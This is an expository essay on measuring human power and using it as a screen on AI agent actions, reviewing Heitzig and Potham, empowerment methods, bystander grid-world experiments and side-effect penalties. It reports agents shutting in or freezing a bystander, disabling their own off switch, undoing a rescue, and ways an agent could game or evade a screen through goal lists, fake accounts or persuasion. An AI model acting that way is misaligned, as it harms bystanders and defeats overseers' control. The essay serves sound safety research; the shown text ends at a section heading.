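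The fifth axiom is a preference for reliability, which means that power must rise if one goal becomes more attainable and another, already less attainable, becomes less so by the same amount. The sixth requires that delaying every goal equally does not reverse the order of two situations. These two leave only powers of $C$ with an exponent above 1. The logarithm comes from the seventh, which requires power to add up across unrelated parts of life. Someone with four options at work and eight at home has 32 combinations, so their power is $2 + 3 = 5$ bits. The proof of this step assumes that the capability for a joint goal is the product of the capabilities for the two separate goals. With discounting, this is only approximately true, because the product counts the same hour's wait twice.

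The axioms don't fix $\zeta$ at 2. Heitzig and Potham argue for that value mainly on grounds of symmetry. A person who can bring about any of $k$ outcomes at will has $\log_2 k$ bits of power, and setting $\zeta$ to 2 gives her $-\log_2 k$ bits if chance picks the outcome instead. But elsewhere they require every state to belong to at least one goal, so her present situation always counts as one attained goal and her power never falls below zero. Under that rule, the four half-chance goals are worth 1 bit instead of 0, and the symmetry disappears.

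The list of goals matters even more than the exponent. Suppose someone has four attainable goals and an action would cost her one of them. The loss is $\log_2(4/3) \approx 0.42$ bits, which the purchasing agent's pass mark of 0.5 would allow. If the list divides that goal into five varieties, the same action takes her from eight goals to three, a loss of 1.42 bits, and the screen discards it. Padding the list with goals that come true whatever she does, such as the sun rising tomorrow, has the opposite effect, because the formula counts those too. With twelve of them on the list, she could lose all four of her real options and the measured loss would be only $\log_2(16/12)$, again 0.42 bits.

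Heitzig and Potham recognise the first problem, and in an appendix they suggest treating every state as its own goal, so that nobody has to draw up a list. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* had rejected this idea a year earlier, because single states seemed too specific to be goals in a complex world and the measure would change whenever someone refined the world model. It preferred a list on which every course of events fulfils exactly one goal. This deals with the sunrises, but someone still has to decide how finely to divide the rest. The axiom that all goals count alike is contestable for the same reason, since losing contact with one's children would count no more than losing a brand of tea. Designers who use the measure in a screen should probably fix the list before the agent starts work, so that the agent cannot choose a convenient one.

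### People who make mistakes

Channel capacity is calculated as if a person could pick out any action physically open to them. Cannell points out that anyone could, right now, type a string of characters that would give them control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. By this measure the money is within their reach, although nobody could work out the string. Under Heitzig and Potham's measure, the goal of taking the money has a capability of almost zero, provided that the model of human behaviour is realistic.

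They sketch a model in which the person with some probability acts from habit, which includes following social norms. Otherwise she weighs her options and chooses by a softmax rule, like the one in the purchasing example, so she usually but not always picks the best action for her goal. Her choice also depends on what she believes other people will do, and those beliefs may be wrong. How strongly the rule favours the best action can vary between states, so an agent that leaves someone tired or confused reduces her power even if all her options remain open.

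Suppose each option on a long menu serves a different goal, and the person chooses with strength $\beta = 3$. In the model, the option she wants has a weight of $e^3 \approx 20$, and every other option has a weight of 1.

| Options on the menu | Chance that she picks the one she wants | Power ($\zeta = 2$) | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 87% | 1.60 bits | 2.00 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 bits | 4.25 bits |
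| 100 | 17% | 1.51 bits | 6.64 bits |

Power is greatest when the person has $(e^{\beta}-1)/(\zeta-1)$ options, which is about 19 here. An agent that maximised empowerment would keep adding options indefinitely, while one that maximised Heitzig and Potham's measure would stop before the person became overwhelmed.

This result is dangerous for a screen, because an agent using the model could remove 81 of a person's 100 options and record a gain of 0.89 bits. The gain may be real for someone facing a confusing form under time pressure, but people can also search a long menu, ignore most of it or ask for advice, and a simple softmax model leaves all of this out. If the model underestimates how well people choose, the screen will approve restrictions that take away options they could have used. A cautious designer could calculate the loss twice, once for fallible people and once for fully competent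 ones, and discard any action that fails either test.

The 2025 version of the model also assumes that people expect the worst from the robot unless it has committed to something better. Heitzig and Potham include this assumption to give a robot that maximises human power a reason to make commitments, and they say they don't mean it to be realistic. A screen doesn't need that incentive and works better with an accurate model.

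### Estimating power in larger worlds

If an agent's world model is small and never returns to an earlier state, the agent can calculate $C$ and $I$ exactly by working backwards from the final states for each goal. With larger models, it has to estimate them. Heitzig and Potham (2025) describe a two-phase learning procedure. The agent first learns, in simulation, how a fallible person would pursue each possible goal. It then keeps that behaviour fixed while it learns how likely each goal is to succeed, how much power this adds up to, and what it should do itself. Instead of going through every goal each time, it samples goals at random and scales up the result.

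Heitzig and Potham tested this on a small grid where a locked door separated a simulated person from the square she wanted to reach. The robot did not know which square that was and treated every open square as a possible goal. With $\zeta = 2$ and a discount factor of 0.99, it learned in all five training runs to fetch the key, unlock the door and step aside to let her pass. This is a proof of concept for maximising power in a tiny world with one person. They are unsure whether the second phase will always converge, because the robot's behaviour and its estimate of power keep changing each other.

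A screen also requires more accurate estimates than maximising does. An agent that maximises power can do well if its estimates rank actions roughly correctly, but a screen compares the size of a loss with a fixed number. Squaring makes that size harder to estimate. If the agent simulates one attempt at each goal, it records either 1 or 0, and squaring changes neither. Four goals that each have a half chance of success then produce an average total of 2, which gives 1 bit of power instead of the correct 0. Averaging ten attempts at each goal before squaring lowers the expected total to 1.1, or 0.14 bits. The error overstates how much uncertain goals add to power, so an agent that estimated power this way would underestimate the harm of making a certain success uncertain.

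Heitzig and Potham's companion paper, which is meant to cover estimation at scale, does not seem to have appeared. Most of the practical work so far concerns empowerment or stand-ins for it. In 2020 Yuqing Du and colleagues let simulated people act at random and measured the variance of the states they ended up in. This takes little computation, but variance measures how far apart those states are rather than how many there are. Someone who can reach only the two ends of a corridor, each 10 metres from her, has a variance of 100. Someone who can reach any of 21 evenly spaced points along the same corridor has far more choice, but a variance of about 37.

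Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues used the diversity of reachable states instead. According to Cannell, their assistant learned to open a door for another agent and, if it looked far enough ahead, to get out of the way. When it looked less far ahead, it blocked the other agent's path to a narrow tunnel that led to a large reward, because being in the tunnel seemed to offer few choices. In a game of tag, assistants that protected the other agent's choices did better than ones trained directly for the task. Cannell presumes they did better because they received feedback more often.

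Vivek Myers and colleagues (2024) moved to *contrastive* learning, which trains a neural network to distinguish real pairs of situations and later outcomes from mismatched ones. If knowing a person's action helps the network identify what came later, the action had influence. This method doesn't require listing states, so it can handle more complex environments, but it still estimates influence without considering anyone's goals.

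*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) extends these ideas to language models with a method called EELMA, which measures the power of the AI agents themselves, not of the people around them. It adapts a theorem from Myers and colleagues in which an agent's influence sets a lower bound on its average reward across goals, if the agent gives enough weight to future reward. The theorem would usefully link the two kinds of measure, but one of its assumptions is *ergodicity*, which roughly means that every state remains reachable from every other. That assumption fails if someone can lock a door permanently, and a screen exists largely to catch such cases.

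*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) deals with people's power when an assistant suggests text. In effect, the assistant writes the predictable parts, since a person would gain little influence by writing them. The method estimates that influence from the probability that a pre-trained language model, standing in for the person, assigns to the next piece of text. A probability of one half gives an estimate of 1 bit, and a probability of 1 in 1,024 gives 10 bits. The estimate is an upper bound, because unpredictable typing can also be noise. A screen needs a lower bound, because it must ensure that a person has at least a certain amount of power left, and an upper bound can stay high while her real influence disappears.

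Ruiz-Serra and colleagues offer a lower bound that designers could calculate from records of a system in use, although it applies to a third quantity. They call it *goal revelation*: how much an observer could learn about a person's goal from what happened. The calculation needs the share of interactions in which people got what they were after, $\bar P$, and the share in which they would have got it by chance, $q$:

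$$\text{revelation}\;\ge\;\bar P\log_2\frac{\bar P}{q}+(1-\bar P)\log_2\frac{1-\bar P}{1-q}$$

If there are eight possible goals and a typical interaction satisfies two of them, $q$ is 25%. A success rate of 90% then guarantees 1.37 bits, while a rate of 50% guarantees only 0.21 bits. Subtracting chance also excludes outcomes that would happen whatever the person wanted, such as sunrises.

People can fail to get what they want even when revelation is high. In one of the paper's examples, people who use one interface achieve their goal 90% of the time. A second interface has its connections swapped, so anyone who pursues one goal gets the result meant for the other. An observer can read people's goals equally well from both, at 0.9 bits, but nobody succeeds with the second. Designers would therefore have to track the success rate too. The calculation also requires knowing each person's goal,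 so someone would have to ask them. It uses only past interactions, so it cannot replace the prediction used for screening before the system acts, though over time it could show that those predictions were too optimistic.

### Wanting to spend power

People don't always want as much power as possible. Someone who spends several hundred dollars on a dinner gives up everything else the money could have bought, but her options would be of little use to her if she never spent anything. Parents and monks give up far more. Cannell concedes that empowerment can't be the only human value, since organisms that valued nothing else would never mate. He argues that the values furthest from empowerment are also the most likely to change, so building today's versions of them into a powerful AI would be dangerous. But this argument concerns the distant future and does little to address people's wish to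 give up some power for other things now.

The objection is stronger against an agent that maximises human power than against one with a screen. A screen allows losses up to the pass mark, and it restricts only what the agent does, so she can always book the table herself. The screen becomes a nuisance when she asks the agent to book it. Suppose her savings would cover any one of eight things, and after dinner she could still afford three of the other seven. Counting the dinner as a goal attained, her goals fall from eight to four. That is a loss of 1 bit, which the purchasing agent's pass mark would rule out.

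Heitzig and Potham mention a possible compromise in which the agent weights each goal by the probability that the person has it and keeps updating the weights. If the agent gives dinner a weight of 0.65 and each of the seven alternatives 0.05, the weighted sum falls only from 1 to 0.8, a loss of 0.32 bits, and the booking goes through. But the agent now has to guess what she wants, which the measure was meant to make unnecessary. The weighting would also again allow a helpful system to narrow people's choices, as one did in the simulation by Mitelut and colleagues. An assistant that gradually taught her to want only one thing could then take away her other options with almost no measured loss.

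### Where wants come from

Steven Byrnes, who works on safety plans for AI systems that resemble the human brain, raises a deeper objection in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. He was looking for a precise concept of manipulation that such a system could respect, and he concludes that there may be none. He argues that in everyday thinking, a person's choices begin with a self that nothing else causes. Empowerment then means that this self gets what it wants, and manipulation means that the choice traces back to somebody else, as when Bob lies about what a button does and another person presses it.

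But wants have causes, including hunger hormones, upbringing and the last conversation someone had. The better an observer can model a person, the less sense it makes to treat her choices as the start of a causal chain. Byrnes expects very capable AI to have accurate models of people, so he doubts that a motivation based on the everyday concept would last in such an AI. He also thinks the everyday concept gives no principled way to separate good advice from manipulation, since both change what people want.

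Heitzig and Potham's formula requires only a model that takes a goal as input and returns behaviour, so it doesn't need uncaused choices. A thermostat with four settings that reliably produce four temperatures would have 2 bits of power, although nobody thinks it has free will. If programmers write the formula by hand, it also stays the same when the agent learns more about brains, unlike a motivation that the agent has to maintain itself.

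This reply leaves two parts of the objection unanswered. A simple model of a person has a slot for her goal, but a detailed model of her brain does not, and there may be many ways to alter that model so that she wants to learn the piano. Some of these alterations would also make her more patient or more stubborn, and would give different chances of success. Heitzig and Potham take the behaviour model as given, so they don't say which alteration is right.

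The other part concerns manipulation, which the measure can miss because capability depends on what the resident could attain if she wanted it. A screen would stop the robot from locking the living room, but the robot could instead persuade her that she never wants to go in there. If she could still use the room whenever she changed her mind, none of her capabilities would fall, so the screen would allow the persuasion.

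Byrnes reviews several ways to rule out manipulation directly. Max Harms has suggested, as a stopgap, comparing what a person values with what she would have valued if the AI had done nothing, and penalising any difference. Byrnes replies that even plain facts can change what people want, so the penalty would also apply to honest information. A second idea is to compare what she wants with what she would conclude after unlimited reflection in good conditions. Byrnes thinks this is worth considering but doesn't know how anyone could train a system to care about it.

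He has more sympathy for a third idea, that an AI should give people relevant information without steering them towards wanting any particular thing. He rejects it because he hopes to use advanced AI to explain new and difficult truths, and he thinks it can't do that well unless it cares whether people end up understanding them. This objection is serious for an AI that does research and teaches people the results. But a purchasing agent rarely has to change anyone's mind, so its designers could add such a rule as a separate check alongside the measure of power without making it much less useful.

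## Adding up power across people, time and chance

The purchasing agent screened its contracts only for their effect on the manager's power. Contracts also affect suppliers and warehouse staff, and an action that gives one person more choices often leaves someone else with fewer. In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how an AI assistant that tries to increase just one person's influence affects other people.

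### A bystander in the hallway

They built small grid worlds containing an assistant, the *user* it serves and a *bystander*. Each person takes the shortest route to a star, in some worlds after picking up a key. Each earns a separate reward for arriving and both can stand on the star at once, so they don't compete. Neither can walk through the other or through boxes, which only the assistant can move. The assistant doesn't know where either person wants to go. It learns by trial and error to maximise the user's empowerment, which it estimates by simulating random moves.

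In the first world, the user starts in a corner behind boxes. The assistant learns to push a box to the right, where it blocks a hallway and shuts the bystander in. The user would have gained just as much if the assistant had stepped aside and left the box alone. The assistant could pull the box back afterwards but never does, because its objective doesn't include the bystander.

Yang and colleagues varied what the assistant could do. An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them helped the user less and harmed the bystander about as much. An assistant without a body, which could move any box from anywhere, also disempowered the bystander. When they let the assistant freeze the bystander for four time steps, it did so more often as training went on, although nobody had rewarded it for freezing. This is probably because the two people get in each other's way, so holding one still can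 leave the other more room. Three other objectives, including the number of squares the user could reach, produced the same pattern.

To see how often this happens, they moved the key and the star around the first world to make 110 versions. The bystander lost power in 106 of them. In the other four, the star was in the hallway, where the assistant couldn't push the box into place. That rate is a poor guide to other settings, because they designed the layout by hand around a bottleneck. A later version of the paper, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, uses 400 random layouts, and the bystander lost power in 27% to 96% of them, depending on the condition. But these layouts still all start with the user behind boxes and the bystander's route clear, so the bystander has power to lose.

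The later version also contains a proof about *trade-off actions*, which raise the user's empowerment and lower the bystander's. Suppose an assistant takes ten more of these than some reference assistant would, and each lowers the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.2 bits. The bystander then ends up at least 2 bits worse off, minus anything she gains from other differences in the assistant's behaviour. This is nearly true by definition, and it assumes that the assistant favours such actions. It is useful for identifying what a screen should look for. For example, closing a passage shrinks the set of squares a bystander can reach, and a world model can detect that without information about her goals.

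As their main remedy, Yang and colleagues had the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Across the 106 layouts where the original assistant had harmed the bystander, her empowerment now rose in 52% and didn't change significantly in the rest. They had expected this remedy to fall short. However, users earned significantly less reward than they did with an assistant that served only them. Yang and colleagues doubt that the method would work with many bystanders, because the assistant has to know which actions are open to each of them.

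Nobody tested a screen in these worlds, but in the first one it might have left the user no worse off. The screen would have discarded the push that shut the bystander in and kept the option of stepping aside, which helped the user equally. By contrast, an assistant maximising the sum would have pushed the box if doing so had given the user 3 bits and taken 2 from the bystander.

### One number for everyone

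Heitzig and Potham combine people's power in a way that gives more weight to those who have little. If $I_h$ is the power of person $h$ in bits, the aggregate is:

$$P=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

The parameter $\xi$ (xi) sets how strongly the aggregate penalises inequality. When $\xi$ is 1, for example, someone who can reliably attain $N$ goals adds $1/N$ to the sum, so a person with 16 attainable goals adds $1/16$ and a person with one adds 1. The sum is higher when people have less power, and the minus sign reverses this so that a higher aggregate means more power.

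| First person | Second person | Sum | $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 2 bits | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| 3 bits | 1 bit | 0.625 | 0.68 bits |
| 4 bits | 0 bits | 1.0625 | −0.09 bits |
| 20 bits | 0 bits | 1.000001 | just below 0 bits |

Each of the first three pairs has 4 bits in total, but $P$ falls as the division becomes less equal. $P$ cannot rise above zero while one person has no power, however much the other has, as in the last row.

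Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from axioms similar to those for one person's power, including the one about equal delays. A new axiom requires that adding a person with unlimited power leave $P$ unchanged. They then need only one of two further axioms. The first requires $P$ to rise when power moves from a stronger person to a weaker one. The second requires that some losses to one person outweigh any possible gain to an equally powerful person. The formula satisfies both, so a reader who accepts either one has to accept the other.

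Their most striking result concerns a person's last choice. Suppose several people have 1 bit each, enough to choose between two things, and an action leaves one of them with no choice at all. No gain to $k$ of the others can make up for this if

$$k\le 2^{\xi}-1$$

With $\xi = 1$, that covers one other person. At first, the two people each add a half, so the sum is 1. Afterwards, the person who lost her choice adds 1 and the other still adds something above zero, so the sum rises and $P$ falls, however much the other person gained. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* sets $\xi$ to 1 for this reason.

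The protection weakens quickly as more people benefit. If two others benefit, raising each from 1 bit to slightly more than 2 makes up for the loss. If a hundred benefit, each needs to gain only 0.015 bits, which is like going from 2 attainable goals to 2.02. To rule out such trades when 8 billion people benefit, designers would have to set $\xi$ to about 33. At that value, someone with one bit more than the least powerful person counts for less than an eight-billionth as much, so $P$ depends almost entirely on the least powerful people.

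Among people who have plenty of options, one person's gain can easily make up for another's loss. Suppose two people can each attain 20 goals, $\xi$ is 1, and one of them loses a goal. Two extra goals for the other person make up for the loss. If that person could already attain 40 goals, it would take five extra.

The aggregate has a more serious weakness as the basis for a screen. In a town of a million people with 10 bits each, reducing one person to zero lowers $P$ by only 0.0015 bits. With a pass mark of half a bit, an agent could do this to 404 people in a single action. An agent that strictly maximised $P$ would still avoid the loss unless gains elsewhere made up for it, because it has no threshold below which losses are allowed. A pass mark chosen for one value of $\xi$ also doesn't suit another, because $\xi$ changes the scale of $P$. If everyone loses 0.3 bits, $P$ falls by 0.3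 bits when $\xi$ is 1 and by 0.6 when $\xi$ is 2.

### Adding up over time and chance

An action can leave everyone's power intact today and reduce it next year. Heitzig and Potham therefore define a long-term measure, $L$, which covers every possible future from the present state $s_t$ onwards:

$$L(s_t)=-\log_2\mathbb E\Big[\Big(\sum_{u\ge t}\gamma_r^{\,u-t}\,2^{-\eta P(s_u)}\Big)^{\rho}\Big]$$

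The term $2^{-\eta P(s_u)}$ is the *shortfall* of power at time $u$. The formula adds up the shortfalls along each possible future and averages over futures. The logarithm and minus sign then turn the result back into a measure of power. The formula's three parameters are value judgements.

The agent's discount factor, $\gamma_r$, makes later shortfalls count for less. If a step lasts a day and $\gamma_r$ is 0.99, a shortfall a year from now has 2.6% of the weight of one today. A permanent loss of power starting in five years would hardly affect $L$, since its weight would be about one hundred-millionth. If $\gamma_r$ were 0.9999, the weight would be 83%. A screen meant to catch permanent losses therefore needs a discount factor extremely close to 1.

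The parameter $\eta$ (eta) penalises uneven power over time. With $\eta = 1$ and no discounting, two days with $P$ at 2 bits have a total shortfall of 0.5, while a day at 4 bits and a day at 0 have a total of 1.06. The steady course is therefore better, as the equal division was for two people.

This penalty concerns humanity as a whole, so it can overlook what happens to individuals. Suppose Anna and Ben take turns, so that each has 1 bit on one day and 2 bits on the other. In a second arrangement, Anna has 1 bit on both days and Ben has 2. In both cases, one person has 1 bit and the other has 2 on each day, so $P$ is the same. $L$ therefore can't distinguish taking turns from some people permanently having less power, whatever the parameters.

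In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham describe an alternative that combines each person's power over their lifetime before adding across people. With $\xi = 2$ and the other parameters at 1, taking turns ranks higher under this version. They chose the other order, which adds across people first, because it gives a single figure for humanity's power at each moment, which helps with comparing generations, and because it turns the shortfall into a penalty that ordinary learning methods can handle. Lifetime power seems the better starting point for a screen meant to stop anyone from permanently losing power.

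The last parameter, $\rho$ (rho), sets how strongly $L$ penalises uncertainty. Even at $\rho = 1$, the agent prefers a certain 2 bits to an even chance of 4 bits or none, because the average shortfall is 0.25 for the certain option and 0.53 for the gamble. Larger values make the agent more cautious but make $L$ much harder to calculate. When $\rho$ is 1, the expected total from any state equals the present shortfall plus $\gamma_r$ times the expected total from the next state. The agent can then work backwards from the final states and store one number for each state, as it does for a single goal.

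With any other value this shortcut fails. Suppose $\rho$ is 2, so that the agent averages the squares of the totals. Late in its plan, it must choose between a certain further shortfall of 5.3 and an even chance of 2 or 8. If it ignores earlier steps, the certain option is better, because its square is about 28 and the gamble's average square is 34. But if earlier steps contribute 20, the gamble is better, because the figures become about 640 for the certain option and 634 for the gamble. An agent planning from the start would therefore choose the gamble, then switch to the certain option if it recalculated at that point using only the remaining shortfall. It can't assign a fixed value to the later state, because the value depends on what came before.

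### Power as an objective and as a constraint

Heitzig and Potham use $L$ mainly as an objective that the agent softly maximises with a softmax rule. They keep the rule's strength, $\beta_r$, finite because their measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and an agent that pursued it without restraint might sacrifice those.

The same appendix also contains an explicit rule for using power as a constraint while the agent helps whoever is currently in charge of it. The rule permits an action in state $s$ if

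$$\mathbb E\big[2^{-L(s')}\big]\le\frac{2^{-\eta P(s)}}{1-\gamma_r}$$

When $\rho$ is 1, the left side is the expected total shortfall from the next state, $s'$, onwards. The right side is what that total would be if humanity's power stayed at its present level forever. In effect, the agent may take only actions that are expected to do at least as well as no change.

The rule still permits gambles with individual people's power. Suppose two people have 2 bits each, the discount factor is 0.9 and the other parameters are 1. The present shortfall is 0.5 per step, so the limit is 5. One action has a 5% chance of permanently leaving one person with 4 bits and the other with none, and otherwise changes nothing. Its expected total is 5.28, so the rule forbids it. If the action also raises both people to 2.2 bits in the other 95% of cases, the total drops to 4.67 and the rule permits it, even though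 a 5% chance of one person losing everything is a large risk to take for a gain of 0.2 bits each. Heitzig's outline of the three stages, which limits the *probability* of a loss, would forbid this gamble if that limit were below 5%.

The choice between objective and constraint also affects what the agent does unasked. If one person has 4 bits and another has none, an agent that maximises power gains more than a bit of $P$ by arranging for them to have 2 each, so it has a reason to take from the first person even if nobody requests it. Heitzig and Potham list redistribution among the effects of their objective and say it isn't clear whether to consider it undesirable. With a constraint, the agent can leave the division as it is and do its task, but then the second person gets no help unless helping her is part of that task.

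### One screen for all or one for each

Designers could screen each person's power separately instead of screening the total, and discard an action if anyone loses more than the pass mark. The table compares the two approaches for three actions, with $\xi = 1$ and a pass mark of 0.5 bits.

| Action | Power before | Power after | Change in $P$ | Largest loss to one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax one rich person to help ten poor ones | 6 bits; 2 each | 5.4 bits; 2.3 each | +0.29 | 0.6 bits |
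| Arrest a man who terrorises three neighbours | 3 bits; 1 each | 0.5 bits; 3 each | +0.59 | 2.5 bits |
| Strip one innocent person to help a hundred others slightly | 2 bits; 2 each | 0 bits; 2.1 each | +0.05 | 2 bits |

A screen on total power allows all three actions, while separate screens block all three. Most people would want to allow the tax and the arrest but block the third, so neither kind of screen gives the results they want.

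Separate screens at least leave the decision to officials, who could still collect the tax or make the arrest themselves. This is satisfactory as long as people do most of the governing. If a tax office came to rely on such agents, the screens would protect existing fortunes, including those that give their owners power over other people.

A compromise would be to screen the total and also set a minimum that nobody may fall below. Heitzig and Potham use a similar idea, *minimal individual rights*, to defend their strong aversion to inequality. A minimum of 1 bit would allow the tax but rule out stripping the innocent person of power. The arrest would still be ruled out, because imprisonment takes away nearly all of a person's options. Lowering the minimum to half a bit would permit the arrest, but it would also lower everyone else's protection to that level. Law enforcement probably needs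 an explicit exception, for instance when a court has ordered the action. The agent would then have to recognise a valid court order, which it can't do from the structure of its world model alone.

Separate screens also become harder to satisfy as the number of people grows. Suppose that for a harmless action, the agent has a 1% chance of wrongly predicting an excessive loss for any given person. With a thousand people and independent errors, only about one in 23,000 harmless actions would pass. To wrongly block only 1% of them, the agent would need an error rate per person of about one in 100,000. Even with accurate predictions, the screen could prevent ordinary competition. When the purchasing agent signs with one supplier, a rival who depended on the order may lose well over half a bit, which would block the deal.

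### Who is on the list

Either kind of screen needs a list of the people it protects. The assistants in the grid worlds harmed the bystander because their list included only one person. Heitzig and Potham expect disputes over who counts as human and over population ethics when their measure covers very large settings. Their formula sums over a given set of people, and changes to that set can produce perverse results.

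If two people have 2 bits each and a third has none, $P$ is −0.58 bits. If the third person dies and the agent drops her from the list, $P$ rises to 1 bit, so the agent would count her death as a large improvement. Keeping her on the list at zero prevents this. Births cause the opposite problem. If only the first two exist and a third is born who will also have 2 bits, $P$ falls from 1 to 0.42 bits, a larger drop than a pass mark of half a bit allows. An agent could avoid this by comparing outcomes only for people alive now, but then it would ignore losses to future generations.

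Mistakes about who belongs on the list also matter. If ten fake accounts with no power join the two real people on the list, taking all of one real person's power lowers $P$ by only 0.1 bits instead of 1.3. Separate screens avoid this dilution but give every fake account a veto. Infants are a harder case because they do belong on the list. A newborn can pursue almost no goals, so at $\xi = 1$ she adds about as much to the sum as 1,024 adults with 10 bits each, and in a maternity hospital the adults' power would hardly count.

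Groups and institutions can do things that no member can do alone, and measures of individual power largely miss this. Suppose 1,001 people vote between two candidates, and each of the others is equally likely to vote either way. One person's vote decides the result about 2.5% of the time, so her preferred candidate wins with probability 51.3%. If an agent replaces the election with a coin toss, that probability falls to 50%. She loses 0.02 bits of power (for $\zeta = 2$) if her only goals are the two results and her present situation, which she has already attained. Every voter's loss is equally small, so the agent could abolish the election and still pass a screen applied to each individual. Together, however, the voters could have chosen either candidate for certain, and by the same formula the electorate loses a full bit.

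In a footnote, Heitzig and Potham suggest measuring the collective power of every group by asking which shared goals its members could attain together, and building $P$ from those figures. Ten people form 1,023 groups, counting single individuals, and thirty form more than a billion, so designers would have to choose which ones to include. They would presumably include an electorate and leave out a cartel, although both give their members power that they lack separately. Designers would have to judge for themselves which institutions deserve protection, because they can't derive that from the structure of a world model.

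## Setting the pass mark

A pass mark of 0.5 bits limits the loss of power an action may cause, whether designers screen each person's power or a total. The loss is measured by comparing the situation the action would lead to with a baseline, which designers have to choose.

### Reduced compared with what?

Suppose the manager from the purchasing example started with 3 bits of power. The agent has since signed a contract that reduced her power by 0.4 bits. A supplier's bankruptcy, which had nothing to do with the agent, reduced it by another 1 bit. She has 1.6 bits left, and the agent is considering another contract that would reduce her power by 0.3 bits.

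| Baseline | Manager's power in the baseline | Loss if the agent signs | Loss if it waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The starting state | 3 bits | 1.7 bits | 1.4 bits |
| The world had the agent never acted | 2 bits | 0.7 bits | 0.4 bits |
| The world if it does nothing at this step | 1.6 bits | 0.3 bits | 0 bits |

With a pass mark of 0.5 bits, the contract passes only under the last baseline. Measured from the starting state, even waiting fails.

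Researchers studied this choice in work on *side effects*, the damage an agent does on the way to its goal because nobody told it not to. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split any penalty for side effects into a baseline and a measure of how far the present state differs from it. Their own measure, *relative reachability*, is:

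$$d(s;s')=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal S}\max\big(R(s';x)-R(s;x),\,0\big)$$

Here $s$ is the present state, $s'$ is the baseline state and $\mathcal S$ is the set of all states. $R(s;x)$ measures how readily the agent can get from $s$ to $x$. It is 1 if the agent is already there, and each step needed multiplies it by a discount factor. The formula averages the drops in $R$ over all states and ignores any state that has become easier to reach. Without discounting, an agent that can no longer reach 2 of 10 states gets a penalty of 0.2. A cruder measure, which checks only whether the agent can get back to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty for anything irreversible, so breaking one vase gets the same penalty as breaking a hundred.

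They tested the baselines in *gridworlds*, small worlds made of squares. In the sushi test, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry person, and the agent should walk to its goal without touching the dish. In the vase test, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. In the box test, it has to push a box out of its way without wedging it in a corner. With discounted relative reachability, the results were:

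| Test | Starting state | Never acted | Nothing at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Takes the dish away | Passes | Passes |
| Vase | Passes | Saves the vase, then puts it back on the belt | Passes |
| Box | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The agent takes the dish away because an eaten meal is an irreversible change from the starting state, whoever eats it. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so the agent is penalised at every step the vase stays intact. It has already collected its reward, so it puts the vase back. These tests isolate bad incentives well but show little about how easily a designer could avoid them. Krakovna and colleagues tuned the penalty's weight for each test using a hidden measure of good behaviour, which nobody has for a real system.

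Both faults get worse when the penalty becomes a screen. Suppose the manager is about to commit her budget in a way that will reduce her power by 1 bit. If the agent measures from the starting state, letting her do so fails the screen, and the only action that passes may be to stop her by losing the paperwork. Under a penalty, the agent could still leave her alone if interfering had large enough drawbacks, but a screen rules that out. Losses that nobody can prevent add the same penalty to every action, so they cancel out when actions are compared, but in a screen they use up the whole allowance.

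With the never-acted baseline, a screen permits the agent to undo its good deeds, though it gives the agent no reason to. If a robot saves a resident's house from a fire that would have left her with 1 bit of power, and she still has 3 bits, the robot may now take away 2.5 of them.

Comparing with inaction at the present step avoids both problems, but it can miss delayed effects. An agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt has broken nothing yet, and by the time the vase falls, the fall is part of the baseline. To catch these effects, the agent can predict two futures, one in which it acts now and then does nothing, and one in which it does nothing from the start. Krakovna and colleagues compare the two futures at every later step, giving later steps less weight.

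### From the agent's options to people's

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced reachable states with attainable rewards. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random, and penalises any change in how well it could do on them:

$$\text{penalty}(s,a)=\sum_i\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

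$Q_i(s,a)$ is the most reward the agent could collect under function $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\varnothing$ is the action of doing nothing. The agent divides the penalty by the sum of $Q_i(s,\varnothing)$ over all $i$, multiplies the result by a weight and subtracts that from its task reward.

The version that predicted nine steps of inaction passed all five gridworld tests. The version that used the starting state as its baseline blocked a pallet that was on its way to a person, and the version that used the never-acted baseline put a rescued vase back on the belt. The version that compared acting with doing nothing only one step ahead disabled its own off switch, because the penalty for doing so was too small. Suppose an auxiliary function gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, with a discount factor of 0.996. Disabling the switch now is worth 250, and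 waiting one step before disabling it is worth 249, so the penalty is 1. A comparison with actually being off would have made the penalty about 250.

In one test, an agent needed as few as five random reward functions to avoid side effects. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) reports that one was enough for an agent to finish its tasks and avoid many side effects in large worlds based on Conway's Game of Life. A big change to a world probably affects many goals at once, so almost any goal can be used to detect it. This is encouraging for estimating human power from a sample of goals, although a screen also has to measure how much power is lost.

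Both methods measure what the *agent* can still do, as Heitzig and Potham point out. When the household robot locks the living room and keeps the key, it can still reach every state it could before, so its relative reachability penalty would be close to zero even though the resident can no longer use the room. The agents in *Conservative Agency* learned not to bump into a person, but that person was an object that disappeared on contact, so bumping into it changed what the agent itself could bring about. The lessons about baselines apply to human power better than the measures do.

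Krakovna and colleagues observe that empowerment could stay the same if an agent swapped the sushi for a vase, because one set of options replaces another of equal size. Human power in bits has the same weakness. If an agent removes four of the manager's eight attainable goals and supplies four new ones, she still has 3 bits. A screen could borrow from relative reachability and count only the original goals she can still attain, which would make this a loss of 1 bit. But nearly every new supplier replaces some options with others, so the stricter count would produce more false blocks.

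### Small losses that add up

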